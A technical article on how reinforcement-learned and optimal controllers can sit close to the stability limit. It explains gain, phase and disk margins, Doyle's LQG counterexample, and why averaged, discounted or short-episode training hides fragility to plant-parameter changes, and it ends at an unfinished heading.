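# Learned controllers near the stability limit: how worst-case plant parameters expose fragile policies

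## Feedback, plant parameters and the stability limit

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system, which control engineers call the plant, into inputs for that system. For example, it might turn the angle of a pendulum into a motor torque. Machine-learning researchers call this rule a policy. Engineers traditionally derive controllers from equations of motion, whereas a learned controller is produced by training. It is usually a neural network whose weights an algorithm adjusts over many simulated runs, or until the network reproduces what an expert did.

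A plant's parameters are physical properties such as mass, length, friction, actuator gain and delay. They differ a little between two copies of the same machine, and they drift with wear, load and temperature. A policy that works well at one set of values may let the plant oscillate or diverge at another. The stability limit is the boundary between the values at which the policy keeps the plant stable and those at which it doesn't. A policy can operate close to this limit while its ordinary results look good.

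Even ordinary changes to the plant can matter. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a small robot that plays video games by moving a joystick. They trained policies directly on the hardware, tried policies from one copy of the robot on another, and found that even small shifts between learning and deployment can degrade performance significantly. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, ran a similar test in simulation with a policy controlling Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner with six joints. When they halved the damping in every joint, as fresh lubricant might, performance dropped drastically because the policy kept applying torques suited to joints with more friction. Both cases are losses of performance. Loss of stability is a more abrupt change, and defining it requires a few more concepts.

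### The closed loop

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, define feedback as a connection between two dynamical systems in which each influences the other. Their early engineering example is the centrifugal governor on a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine slows, the balls fall back, and the throttle opens again. A plant and policy connected this way form a closed loop. Open-loop control applies a fixed sequence of inputs regardless of the plant's state.

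Engineers use feedback because it can make a system insensitive to outside disturbances and to variation in its own components. But feedback can also make a stable system unstable, and it lets sensor noise into the plant. Each part of the loop affects the others, so testing the parts separately isn't enough. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of how low-level controller gains affect robot policies, the low-level controller was stable under smooth commands, and an oscillation appeared only when the learned policy closed the loop.

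According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a learned component in a control loop may correct the controller's output, change its parameters, set targets for a lower-level controller, or supply the predictive model that the controller uses to choose actions. A stability guarantee for fixed gains no longer applies once learning changes the gains, so the survey calls for explicit bounds and a new stability analysis.

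The plant evolves as $s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))$, where $s$ is the state (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity) and $a$ is the input. The policy $\pi$ sets $a = \pi(s)$. An equilibrium is a state $s^*$ that the closed loop maps to itself, $f(s^*, \pi(s^*)) = s^*$, such as a pendulum standing upright and still. It is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Below, "stable" means asymptotically stable.

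Checking stability is hard in general when the policy is a neural network, but close to the equilibrium $s^*$ we can use linearisation, which replaces the plant and the policy by their slopes at $s^*$. Small deviations then follow $s(t+1) = (A + BK)\,s(t)$, where $A$ describes how a deviation carries over on its own, $B$ the effect of the input, and $K$ the slope of the policy. Each step multiplies the deviation along an eigenvector of $A + BK$ by the corresponding eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue magnitude is called the spectral radius. If it is below 1, every small deviation dies out, and if it is above 1, at least one grows. This test is local, so it does not show how large the region of attraction is, meaning the set of starting states from which the plant returns to equilibrium.

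### An example with one state

The smallest loop that shows the problem has one state and one uncertain parameter:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + b\,u(t) + w(t)$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from the operating point, $u$ the input, $w$ noise, and $b$ the actuator gain, with nominal value 1. Left alone, the deviation grows by 10% a step, so this plant needs feedback in the way an upright pendulum does. Take the policy $u = -0.6\,x$. Substituting it gives

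$$x(t+1) = (1.1 - 0.6b)\,x(t) + w(t)$$

Each step multiplies the deviation by a factor of $1.1 - 0.6b$, and the spectral radius is the absolute value of this factor. At the nominal plant the factor is 0.5, so each step halves the deviation. The loop is stable when the factor lies between −1 and 1, which happens when $b$ is between 1/6 and 3.5.

When $b$ is below 1/6, the input is too weak to cancel the natural growth, and $x$ drifts off in one direction. When $b$ is above 3.5, every correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, so $x$ swings from side to side with growing amplitude. The table gives the long-run variance of $x$, which is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ for spectral radius $\rho$ and noise of variance 1.

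| Actuator gain $b$ | Closed-loop factor | Long-run variance of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.01 | grows without bound |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 25.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 1 (nominal) | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 3 | −0.70 | 2.0 |
| 3.4 | −0.94 | 8.6 |
| 3.6 | −1.06 | grows without bound |

Most of the increase in variance occurs near the stability limit. Halving $b$ from its nominal value only doubles the variance, and at $b = 3$, most of the way to the upper limit, the variance is still modest. Testing this policy at a few moderate values of $b$ would give little indication of where the limit lies.

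### Gain, phase and disk margins

A stability margin measures how far the plant can change, in some stated way, before the loop goes unstable. The oldest kind is the gain margin, which *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines as the range of positive factors by which one can multiply the loop gain without losing stability. Since $b$ multiplies the input and its nominal value is 1, the interval from 1/6 to 3.5 is the gain margin of the example. The lower end is above zero because the plant is unstable without control, whereas a plant that is stable by itself can tolerate a complete loss of gain.

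A sine wave sent around the loop comes back scaled and shifted in phase. The phase margin is the extra shift, in degrees, that would bring the loop to its stability limit with the gain unchanged. This extra shift usually comes from delay. In the robot that Javed and colleagues built, the delay from screen to joystick was roughly 165 milliseconds, excluding neural-network computation. The example's phase margin is about 64 degrees, which corresponds to a delay of just under two time steps. The spectral radius is 0.77 with a one-step delay but rises to 1.004 with a two-step delay, making the loop barely unstable.

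The example tolerates either a doubling of the gain or a one-step delay, but not both. The delay lowers the upper limit on $b$ from 3.5 to about 1.67, so the system is unstable at $b = 2$, with a spectral radius of 1.10. The classical margins don't capture this because each is calculated with the other quantity held fixed.

Real plants vary in both at once. Seiler and colleagues show measured responses from many hard disk drives that match the design model at low frequencies and then scatter around it in gain and phase together. The disk margin is their remedy. It multiplies the loop by a complex number, whose size changes the gain and whose angle changes the phase. In the symmetric version the factor is

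$$f = \frac{2+\delta}{2-\delta}, \quad |\delta| < \alpha$$

and the disk margin is the largest $\alpha$ for which the loop is stable for every such $f$. There is a formula for it. If $L$ is the loop's frequency response and $S = 1/(1+L)$, the margin is 1 divided by the peak of $|S - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ over all frequencies. For the example the peak is 0.9 and the margin 1.11. That guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.29 to 3.5 with no phase change, for phase shifts up to 58 degrees with no gain change, and for every combination inside the disk.

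The classical margins can suggest much more robustness than the disk margin does. In one example from Seiler and colleagues, the loop stays stable if the gain alone increases by a factor of up to 3.6, or if the phase alone shifts by up to 29 degrees. Its disk margin is only 0.46, and their construction finds that raising the gain by about 23% while shifting the phase by about 23 degrees destabilises it. They also give an extreme example of a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin from 0.2 to 2.1 that a small combined change destabilises. They remark that such loops weren't much of an issue when engineers shaped simple controllers by hand. Automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the combined one worse, and neural networks are a very rich class. For plants with several uncertain channels, the disk margin extends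 to simultaneous changes in all of them, and the structured singular value generalises the idea further.

These definitions assume a linear loop, and a neural network has no frequency response in the ordinary sense. One option is to linearise the network at the equilibrium. Alternatively, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, restate the disk margin in the time domain as a bound on how much an unknown block in the loop can amplify a signal's energy. This form also applies to nonlinear policies. They motivate the work by noting that the US Federal Aviation Administration writes gain and phase margins into its regulations, while standard training of a neural-network controller gives no guarantee about the closed loop.

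### Disturbance, measurement error and a changed plant

Tests of "robustness" often put several unlike things under one heading. A disturbance comes from outside the loop, like a gust of wind. A measurement error makes the policy act on a wrong value of the state. A parameter change alters the plant itself. Writing $e$ for an error added to the measurement, the example becomes

$$x(t+1) = (1.1 - 0.6b)\,x(t) - 0.6b\,e(t) + w(t)$$

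The disturbance $w$ and the measurement error $e$ are both added terms. At the nominal plant, a disturbance of magnitude at most 1 can hold $x$ at most 2 away from zero in the long run, and a measurement error of magnitude at most 1 can hold it at most 1.2 away. Doubling the disturbance doubles the bound but does not change the factor multiplying $x(t)$. Of $w$, $e$ and $b$, only $b$ changes that factor, so only a change in $b$ can destabilise a linear loop.

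A sensor that reads four times the true value has an error proportional to $x$. This has the same effect as multiplying the gain by four, which is enough to cause instability in the example, so such an error should be grouped with the parameter changes even if a test labels it differently. Real plants are also nonlinear. For example, if the actuator can deliver at most 1 unit of input, then at $b = 1$ it can no longer offset the growth once $x$ passes 10. If a single hard push takes the state beyond that point, the controller can't bring it back. The equilibrium is still stable, but the state is now outside its region of attraction.

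Two studies from 2026 tested parameter errors and disturbances separately. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared controllers that also decide how long to wait before the next control update, first with the mass up to 30% off and then under added disturbances. The lighter plant was the dangerous one. At 0.7 times the nominal mass, the classical version failed on both a pendulum and a pole on a cart, because the plant moved faster than the nominal model allowed for. The learned version stayed stable by updating more often. Under disturbances, every episode finished safely, but a safety filter intervened more as the disturbances grew, which makes the contrast with the mass errors less clear.

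*Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested a learned pendulum policy on a tilting board, with action delays of 5 and 10 milliseconds. The board's motion is a disturbance, and the delay is a plant parameter. With a 5-millisecond delay, tilting the board about one axis had little effect, with success rates of 97.8% to 98.6%, compared with 98.6% on a still board. Success fell at the longer delay, most of all when the board moved about both axes. The disturbance and the delay worsened each other's effects. A linear stability calculation wouldn't capture this interaction, because success here also depends on how far the state strays.

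A policy is fragile if a small change in plant parameters makes it lose stability or most of its performance. Classical control also calls a controller fragile when its loop is highly sensitive to changes in the controller's own coefficients. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (Li, Shakouri and Camlibel, 2025) traces that problem to Keel and Bhattacharyya. Fragility to plant changes depends on the plant's current parameters as well as on the policy. The example policy is far from fragile at $b = 1$, but it is fragile on a machine with an actuator gain of 0.2, where a further 17% loss of gain takes the loop to its stability limit.

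### Training and the average

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The policy acts on the plant, usually a simulated one, and receives a reward at every step, for example a penalty on the squared deviation. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected total

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Vernade and colleagues describe the common actor-critic scheme. One network, the critic, estimates the total reward that will follow a given action in a given state. Each update draws a batch of stored experience, 256 transitions in their Half-Cheetah run, and moves the critic's estimate towards the observed reward plus its own estimate for the next state. The other network, the actor, is the policy, and the update shifts it towards actions with higher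 estimated value. Half-Cheetah was running after about 200,000 steps.

The objective contains no term for stability, so a designer who wants stability has to express it through the reward, as Vernade and colleagues note. For a linear plant with a suitable quadratic cost, the optimal policy also stabilises the plant, because the remaining cost shrinks along every trajectory. But this result applies only to the plant as modelled, and gives no minimum distance to the nearest plant that the same policy fails to stabilise. John Doyle's 1978 example shows that this distance can be arbitrarily small for an optimal controller working from noisy measurements.

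Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a network to an expert's recorded actions by supervised learning. The fit is never perfect, and in a closed loop a small error in one action changes the next state, which changes the next action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some problems these errors compound exponentially with the length of the task for any smooth, deterministic imitator, even though the plant is stable both with and without the expert. They construct two plants, each with its own expert, such that either expert would destabilise the other's plant. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which plant is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe on both but would imitate badly, and any policy that imitates well destabilises one of them. Zhang, Pfrommer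 and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed that when the plant is stable on its own, a policy can avoid this compounding by using less feedback, playing several predicted actions in a row before it looks at the state again.

Whichever method produced the policy, its developers usually report an average over runs. Suppose they draw $b$ uniformly between 0.15 and 1.85, so that its mean is the nominal 1. About one draw in a hundred falls below 1/6, where the loop is unstable. Even at $b = 0.15$, the deviation grows by only 1% a step. Without noise, a 20-step run with this $b$ that starts at $x = 1$ ends at 1.22, which barely changes the average. After 1,000 steps, the same run would have reached about 21,000.

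The parameter set contains all the values a policy is required to handle, and the worst-case parameters are the values in that set at which the policy performs worst by a stated measure. If the set for $b$ ran from 0.5 to 1.5, the worst case would be $b = 0.5$, with about twice the nominal variance and no instability anywhere in the set. If the set started at 0.15 instead, the worst case would be a plant that the policy does not stabilize. For one parameter and a linear policy, two lines of algebra are enough to find the worst case. There is no such formula for a neural network controlling a plant with a dozen uncertain parameters, and often the only number available is average performance, which may not show how the policy performs on the worst plant in the set.

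## Why training can leave a policy close to instability

Performance averaged over plants is a poor warning of instability, because performance hardly changes until a plant is near the stability limit, and few of the plants are that near. This is easy to calculate in the one-state example, where the long-run variance is $1/(1-p^2)$ and the closed-loop factor is $p = 1.1 - 0.6b$.

Suppose a developer draws the actuator gain $b$ uniformly between 0.2 and 1.8. The policy stabilises every plant in this range. The factor $p$ is then uniform between 0.02 and 0.98, and the mean variance is

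$$\frac{1}{0.96}\int_{0.02}^{0.98}\frac{dp}{1-p^2} \approx 2.4$$

At the worst plant, $b = 0.2$, the variance is about 25. Plants with $b$ below 0.3 make up one draw in sixteen and contribute almost a third of the mean variance. But that mean is only 2.4, which doesn't look alarming next to the nominal 1.3.

The gap between the worst variance and the mean widens as the range approaches the limit. With the lower end at 0.1683, where $p$ is 0.999, the worst variance is 500, twenty times as large as before, while the mean has risen to 3.9. The integral grows like the logarithm of the worst variance, so each further tenfold increase adds only about 1.2 to the mean.

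In theory, the average cost does respond once the parameter range crosses the stability limit. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines domain randomization as minimising an average of infinite-horizon costs, which is infinite if the policy fails to stabilise a set of plants that has nonzero probability. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) shortens each policy update until the new policy stabilises every sampled plant, because the objective may otherwise be unbounded or undefined. An infinite-horizon average therefore also tests stability, but only for the sampled plants. If $b$ ranges from 0.15 to 1.85, about 1% of the plants are unstable, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

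### Short episodes, capped rewards and discounting

A 20-step run is too short to reveal slow instability, and even much longer training episodes can fail to reveal it. At $b = 0.16$ the closed-loop factor is 1.004, so an initial offset grows only about 2.2-fold in 200 steps. The table shows how this slow growth affects the mean squared deviation over an episode that starts at $x = 0$, averaged over $b$ from 0.15 to 1.85.

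| Episode length (steps) | Mean squared deviation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | about 600,000 |
| no end | infinite |

Every row uses the same policy and plants. A developer who trains on 200-step episodes sees an ordinary value, 5.7, and has no reason to suspect that one plant in a hundred is unstable.

Capped rewards can hide the problem at any episode length. If the reward function caps the squared deviation at 100, the unstable 1% of plants can add at most about 1 to the mean. Ending an episode as soon as the state leaves an allowed region limits the loss similarly.

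Discounting is a less obvious cause, and it can hide instability even when episodes never end. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies linear plants with a quadratic cost and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discounted cost is finite whenever $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the spectral radius of the closed loop is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the cost is still finite when deviations grow by up to 0.5% a step, as they do in the loop at $b = 0.16$.

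If the discount factor $\gamma$ is low, the optimal policy can even destabilise the plant. One of the plants that de Brusse and colleagues examine has eigenvalues of 0.97 and −0.97, so it is stable without control. For $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12, the policy that minimises the discounted cost destabilises it. These values are far below those normally used, and the optimal policy is always stabilising once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a similar condition for nonlinear plants, which also bounds how far from optimal a policy can be while remaining stabilising. This bound matters more in practice than the low-$\gamma$ example, because a trained policy is never exactly optimal.

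*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to assess stability from finite data without a model of the plant. The method checks that a Lyapunov function, here a learned measure of how far the state is from equilibrium, decreases on average along sampled trajectories. The probability that the loop is stable rises with both the number and the length of the trajectories. However, the theorem assumes that the closed loop has a long-run distribution, and an exponentially diverging loop has none. The trajectories also have to be longer when the loop settles more slowly, so plants closest to the stability limit need the longest ones. In the one-state example, a deviation takes about 50 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$ at $b = 0.2$, but about 1,000 steps at $b = 0.1683$.

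### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Longer episodes would expose an unstable loop. They would not expose a stable loop with very little room to spare, and the policy with the best possible infinite-horizon cost can be exactly that. Doyle's example from 1978 is a plant with two states:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

The dot means rate of change. The same process noise $w$, of intensity $W$, drives both states, and the only sensor measures $x_1$ with noise $v$ of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. This is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, named for its linear plant, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, and its exact optimum has been known for decades. A Kalman filter runs a model alongside the real plant and corrects the model's states whenever the measurement differs from the prediction.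 The controller then acts on the estimates $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ as if they were the true states.

In Doyle's example the optimal input is $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$ with $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$. The filter corrects both estimates at a rate of $d$ times the prediction error, with $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+W}$. Now let the real actuator be $m$ times as strong as the filter's model assumes. The closed loop has four states, two in the plant and two in the filter, and its characteristic polynomial has the constant term

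$$1 + (1-m)\,df$$

Stability requires this term to be positive, so $m$ must stay below $1 + 1/(df)$. The actuator can be at most 5.6% stronger than modelled when $q = W = 1$, and at most 0.09% stronger when $q = W = 1000$. This tolerance approaches zero as $q$ and $W$ grow.

Training can leave a policy close to instability partly because the cost function penalises the states only through their sum, $x_1 + x_2$. At $q = 1000$, the optimal feedback removes a deviation in that sum at a rate of about 32 per second. A second mode, in which the two states nearly cancel, takes 22 seconds to halve. Speeding it up would require more input and barely reduce the penalty on the sum, so the optimal feedback leaves it slow. A slow mode is already close to the stability limit, and a small error in the filter's model can make it unstable.

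The filter is essential to this. If sensors measured both states exactly, the controller could use $u = -f(x_1+x_2)$, and the characteristic polynomial would be $s^2 + (mf-2)s + 1$, whose constant term no longer contains $m$. At $q = 1000$ this loop is stable for every $m$ above 0.06, even though it has the same slow mode.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost and a fully measured state. The lecture notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explain that it has guaranteed gain and phase margins for any plant and cost weights that meet the standard conditions. In continuous time, with one input, optimality implies $|1 + L| \geq 1$ at every frequency, where $L$ is the loop's frequency response. The loop therefore tolerates any gain factor above one half or a phase shift of up to 60 degrees, and its disk margin is at least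 2/3. The inequality does not hold in general when a filter estimates the state.

The guarantee covers gain and phase but implies little about delay. The control engineer Sigurd Skogestad recalculated Doyle's example in a letter to Doyle, *doyle counterexample*. With full measurement, the loop tolerates a delay of 0.27 seconds at $q = 1$ but only 0.0016 seconds at $q = 10^6$. The guarantee also applies to continuous time, whereas learned policies act in steps. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, give a discrete-time plant with a fully measured state on which the LQR tolerates a gain increase of less than $2\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the weight on the input. At $r = 0.0001$ that is under 2%. The mechanism is similar to the one in Doyle's plant. The cost again penalises only $x_1 + x_2$, and one closed-loop eigenvalue is at about $1 - \sqrt{r}$,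 along a direction in which the two states nearly cancel.

### What policy search finds on the same plant

LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning with incomplete observations, so a learning algorithm can train a policy on Doyle's plant. Venkataraman and Seiler did this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with $q = W = 1000$ and a time step of 0.1 seconds. Their policy was a small linear dynamical system with four adjustable parameters. They ran gradient ascent from 30,000 random settings of these parameters, took 100 steps from each, and kept the best result.

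| | Optimal controller | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Gain margin | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.331° |

By the usual standard of reinforcement learning, this search succeeded, because the policy's cost is 8.3% above the best attainable. But the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker than the simulated one. The actuators of two robots from the same production line could easily differ by more than this. The learned policy has a disk margin of about 0.009, compared with 1.11 for the one-state example.

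Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly by solving matrix equations, whereas an ordinary implementation would estimate both from simulated runs. Their algorithm therefore had the equivalent of unlimited simulation, so too little data can't explain why the policy ended up close to instability. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show what sampling noise would add.

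Venkataraman and Seiler report that increasing the process noise during training reduces the margins on Doyle's plant, even though rougher training conditions might be expected to make a policy more robust. In the formula for the optimal controller, more process noise raises $d$, the rate at which the filter corrects its estimates, and this shrinks the tolerance $1/(df)$. They explain that noise enters the loop from outside, while an error in the plant model is inside it. A policy can learn to reject outside disturbances by reacting strongly, but strong reactions make it less tolerant of changes in the plant. Randomly varying the actuator gain during training widened the margin in their experiments, but somewhat reduced performance.

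The effect of noise depends on where it enters, though. Skogestad found the pattern reversed when the disturbance acts only at the actuator, pushing $x_2$ and not $x_1$. With $q = 1$ and noise intensity 1, the margins were as poor as Doyle's, from 0.908 to 1.08. They widened to 0.517 and 6.05 at intensity $10^6$, and nearly matched those of full measurement at $10^{12}$. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) had described how to adjust the filter to recover the full-measurement loop in this limit.

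The difference comes from what the filter is designed to correct. In the original example, every disturbance pushes both states equally, so the filter corrects both estimates by the same amount. An actuator that is too strong pushes only $x_2$, so equal corrections are wrong. Noise at the actuator affects the plant in the same way as an actuator error, so a filter designed for a lot of this noise will handle both. Extra noise in training may therefore help or harm, depending on whether it resembles the parameter error the policy will encounter.

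### Stable for 100 seconds

More recently, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, trained a recurrent neural network on Doyle's plant to add a correction to the output of a deliberately detuned LQG controller that stabilises the plant. This method, called residual learning, is popular in robotics because the policy works from the start. The experiment used a time step of 0.01 seconds, a training horizon of 100 seconds and even more aggressive cost weights. By Doyle's formula, the continuous-time optimum for those weights tolerates a gain increase of only about 0.003%.

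The residual policies never approached the optimal cost during training, and the results varied widely over ten random seeds. With a slightly smaller learning rate they barely improved on the base controller, and with a larger one the cost fluctuated even more. Some of the policies that appeared during training were clearly unstable. Two others, from epochs 1500 and 4000, had a lower cost than the base controller over the 100-second horizon and appeared to stabilise the plant, but they diverged when Barbara and colleagues ran them for longer.

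In Doyle's plant, 10,000 time steps can be too few to reveal an unstable loop. With the optimal controller for $q = W = 1000$ and an actuator 0.1% too strong, just past the stability limit, the unstable mode grows at about 0.2% per second. It is only 22% larger after 100 seconds, though it would grow about 1,300-fold in an hour. An algorithm that compares costs over 100 seconds can't distinguish this loop from a stable one, so it doesn't favor the stable one.

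Barbara and colleagues also trained the same kind of network using the Youla parameterization, a structure that keeps the loop stable for every setting of the weights. Those policies converged smoothly to a near-optimal cost and remained stable on long runs. The stability guarantee in this experiment holds for the plant as modelled and doesn't by itself provide a margin. The optimum for this problem has almost no margin, and a policy approaches that optimum as its cost nears the optimal cost.

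### The objective, the plant or the learning algorithm

Optimal control can produce this fragility without learning. Doyle's optimal controller is more fragile than the learned policy that Venkataraman and Seiler found. Their search stopped 8.3% short of the optimum, and the resulting policy tolerates a gain increase about fifteen times as large as Doyle's controller does, though a better optimiser would have lost most of that extra margin.

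The result was similar for their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft. The optimal controller has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin that guarantees stability only up to a 0.9% increase in gain. In 25 training runs, the learned policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, and the guaranteed increase ranged from 1.3% to 31%, so all of them were more robust than the optimal controller. Policies with similar costs had very different margins, and nothing in the reward favoured the robust ones.

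Doyle's plant is not especially hard to control either. Skogestad used his usual tuning rules to design a standard PID controller for it, which acts on the error, its integral and its rate of change. The resulting loop tolerates any gain factor above 0.333 and a phase shift of 46 degrees. So a robust policy exists, but minimizing the LQG cost does not favor it.

In the one-state example, the cost weights can directly set the margin. Let the cost be $x^2 + ru^2$ and train on the nominal plant alone. With no penalty on input ($r = 0$), the best policy is $u = -1.1x$, which is stable for $b$ between 0.09 and 1.91. At $r \approx 1.85$, the best policy is the familiar $u = -0.6x$, with limits of 1/6 and 3.5. As $r$ becomes very large, the best policy approaches $u = -0.19x$, and the loop becomes unstable once the actuator loses 48% of its strength. Penalising input therefore makes this loop more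 sensitive to a weak actuator, but on Doyle's plant it widens the margins. A designer who wants robustness from the reward function has to know which case applies, and Venkataraman and Seiler warn that the effect can be hard to predict in complex problems.

A policy can maximise some rewards without stabilising the plant. Barbara and colleagues constructed a problem whose cost is the size of the input plus a penalty for exceeding a threshold. The optimal policy is to apply no input, but their plant is unstable without input, so an algorithm that minimised this cost perfectly would always produce an unstable loop.

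For other plants, no choice of objective would be enough to make the policy robust. Lee and colleagues analyse a plant with inverse response, which initially moves the wrong way after a change of input. A parameter $\xi$ sets how close this behaviour comes to cancelling the plant's own dynamics, and as $\xi$ goes to zero, part of the state becomes unobservable from the sensor. Control theorists have long known that such plants limit the robustness of every controller, so the fragility comes from the plant itself. Changing the plant or adding a sensor may be the only remedy.

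Learning also adds difficulties of its own. The short training horizon selected the residual policies that diverged after 100 seconds, even though their cost is infinite under the true long-run objective. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) proves a related result. When a loop with a fully measured state operates near the stability limit, estimates of the policy gradient become noisy, so updates are least reliable near the limit, where a wrong step does the most damage.

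Lee and colleagues show that a cleverer algorithm can't fully escape this. They consider any method that turns recorded data into a stabilising linear controller and prove a lower bound on its excess cost, meaning how much worse it does than the optimum for the true plant. For large enough $N$, the number of recorded trajectories, the excess cost in the worst case near the true plant is at least

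$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H\, F^{-1}\right)$$

Here $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller is optimal for slightly wrong parameters, and $F$ measures how much information a trajectory carries about those parameters. The bound is large when the parameters that matter most for control are also hard to estimate. It holds for any algorithm, so common techniques such as giving the policy a history of past measurements don't avoid it.

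On a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant, $H$ grows as $r^{-3/2}$, where $r$ is now both the input weight and the sensor noise variance, while $F$ stays roughly constant. Making $r$ a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies the data requirement by a thousand. The optimal cost hardly changes, so one could not tell from the performance figures that the problem had become harder. Contrary to expectation, a better sensor makes learning more difficult, because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive as the sensor improves. A version of the example with a plant that is stable on its own behaves much the same way.

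It is less clear how often real problems look like this. Lee and colleagues call their example contrived, though they add that similar sensitivity arises in plants that respond strongly to inputs in some directions and weakly in others. Skogestad observes that LQG, repackaged in model predictive control, is now used almost everywhere with little mention of the problem, and he wonders whether the problem disappeared because engineers choose reasonable weights. That explanation is less reassuring for learned policies, because an engineer tuning an LQG controller can quickly calculate its margins and change the weights if the margins are poor, while someone training a neural network usually sees only the reward.

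The lower bound also assumes that the learner is fitting the right parameters. Lee and colleagues analyze a case where the learner treats one actuator coefficient as known, but its value is off by a small amount $\varepsilon$. As the data accumulate, the estimate of the other parameter becomes correct on average, yet the excess cost still settles at a level proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$. More data does not reduce it, because the error is in a coefficient that the learner does not estimate.

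## Which plants belong in the test

The worst case depends on the set of plant parameters and the measure of failure. Widening the set can turn a pass into a fail, and changing the measure can change which plant is worst, even if the policy stays the same.

### How engineers set the ranges

The range for a plant parameter usually has to cover manufacturing tolerances, measurement error, and ageing. If an actuator's gain can be up to 5% above or below nominal when new, and can then fall by up to 20% before the actuator is replaced, the range should run from 0.76 to 1.05 times the nominal gain.

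The numbers behind such a calculation are often rough. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, acknowledge that an expert's choice of set may be "fairly arbitrary". They choose only the set's shape, then enlarge it from the nominal plant until it touches the nearest plant that violates a requirement. The set's size at that point is the parametric safety margin. For the one-state example with $u = -0.6x$ and only the actuator gain $b$ uncertain, the nearest failing plant is at $b = 1/6$, so the margin is 0.83. For more complicated plants, the search can miss the nearest failing plant and overestimate the margin.

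The shape of the set still matters. In a box, each parameter can vary over its full range independently of the others, whereas in an ellipsoid its range shrinks as the others move away from nominal. For example, if the growth factor $a$ of the one-state plant, nominally 1.1, can vary by 0.25 either way, and $b$ by 0.5, the closed-loop factor is $a - 0.6b$. The box contains the plant $a = 1.35$, $b = 0.5$, where the factor is 1.05 and the loop is unstable. An ellipse with the same four extremes excludes this plant, and its worst factor is only 0.89. The difference grows with the number of parameters. With ten, the ellipsoid fills about 0.25% of the box and reaches only 32% of the way from the center to a corner.

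If the parameters belong to separate parts and vary independently, the corner plants can exist and the test should include them. But many parameters vary together. A payload raises both a robot's mass and its moment of inertia, so a box covering both ranges includes a heavy robot with the inertia of a light one. Identification errors are often correlated too. Data recorded while the policy $u = -0.6x$ is running determine $a - 0.6b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately, because under this policy a plant with $a = 1.4$ and $b = 1.5$ behaves exactly like the nominal one. The plants that fit the data form a thin strip, and the policy stabilises all of them. A box drawn around the strip would add the plant with $a = 1.4$ and $b = 0.5$, which is unstable under this policy but does not fit the data.

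Crespo and colleagues assume that the parameters stay constant during a run. This is reasonable for wear, but not for a payload that the robot picks up halfway through. In a loop with one state, changing parameters do no harm if the closed-loop factor always stays between, say, −0.9 and 0.9, because the deviation shrinks at every step. With two states this no longer holds. Consider a closed loop that switches between the matrices

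$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each plant has a spectral radius of 0.5, so either one is comfortably stable if it stays fixed. But if the plant alternates between the two at every step, deviations grow about 4.5-fold every two steps, which a test on fixed plants would never detect.

### Plants that no policy can handle

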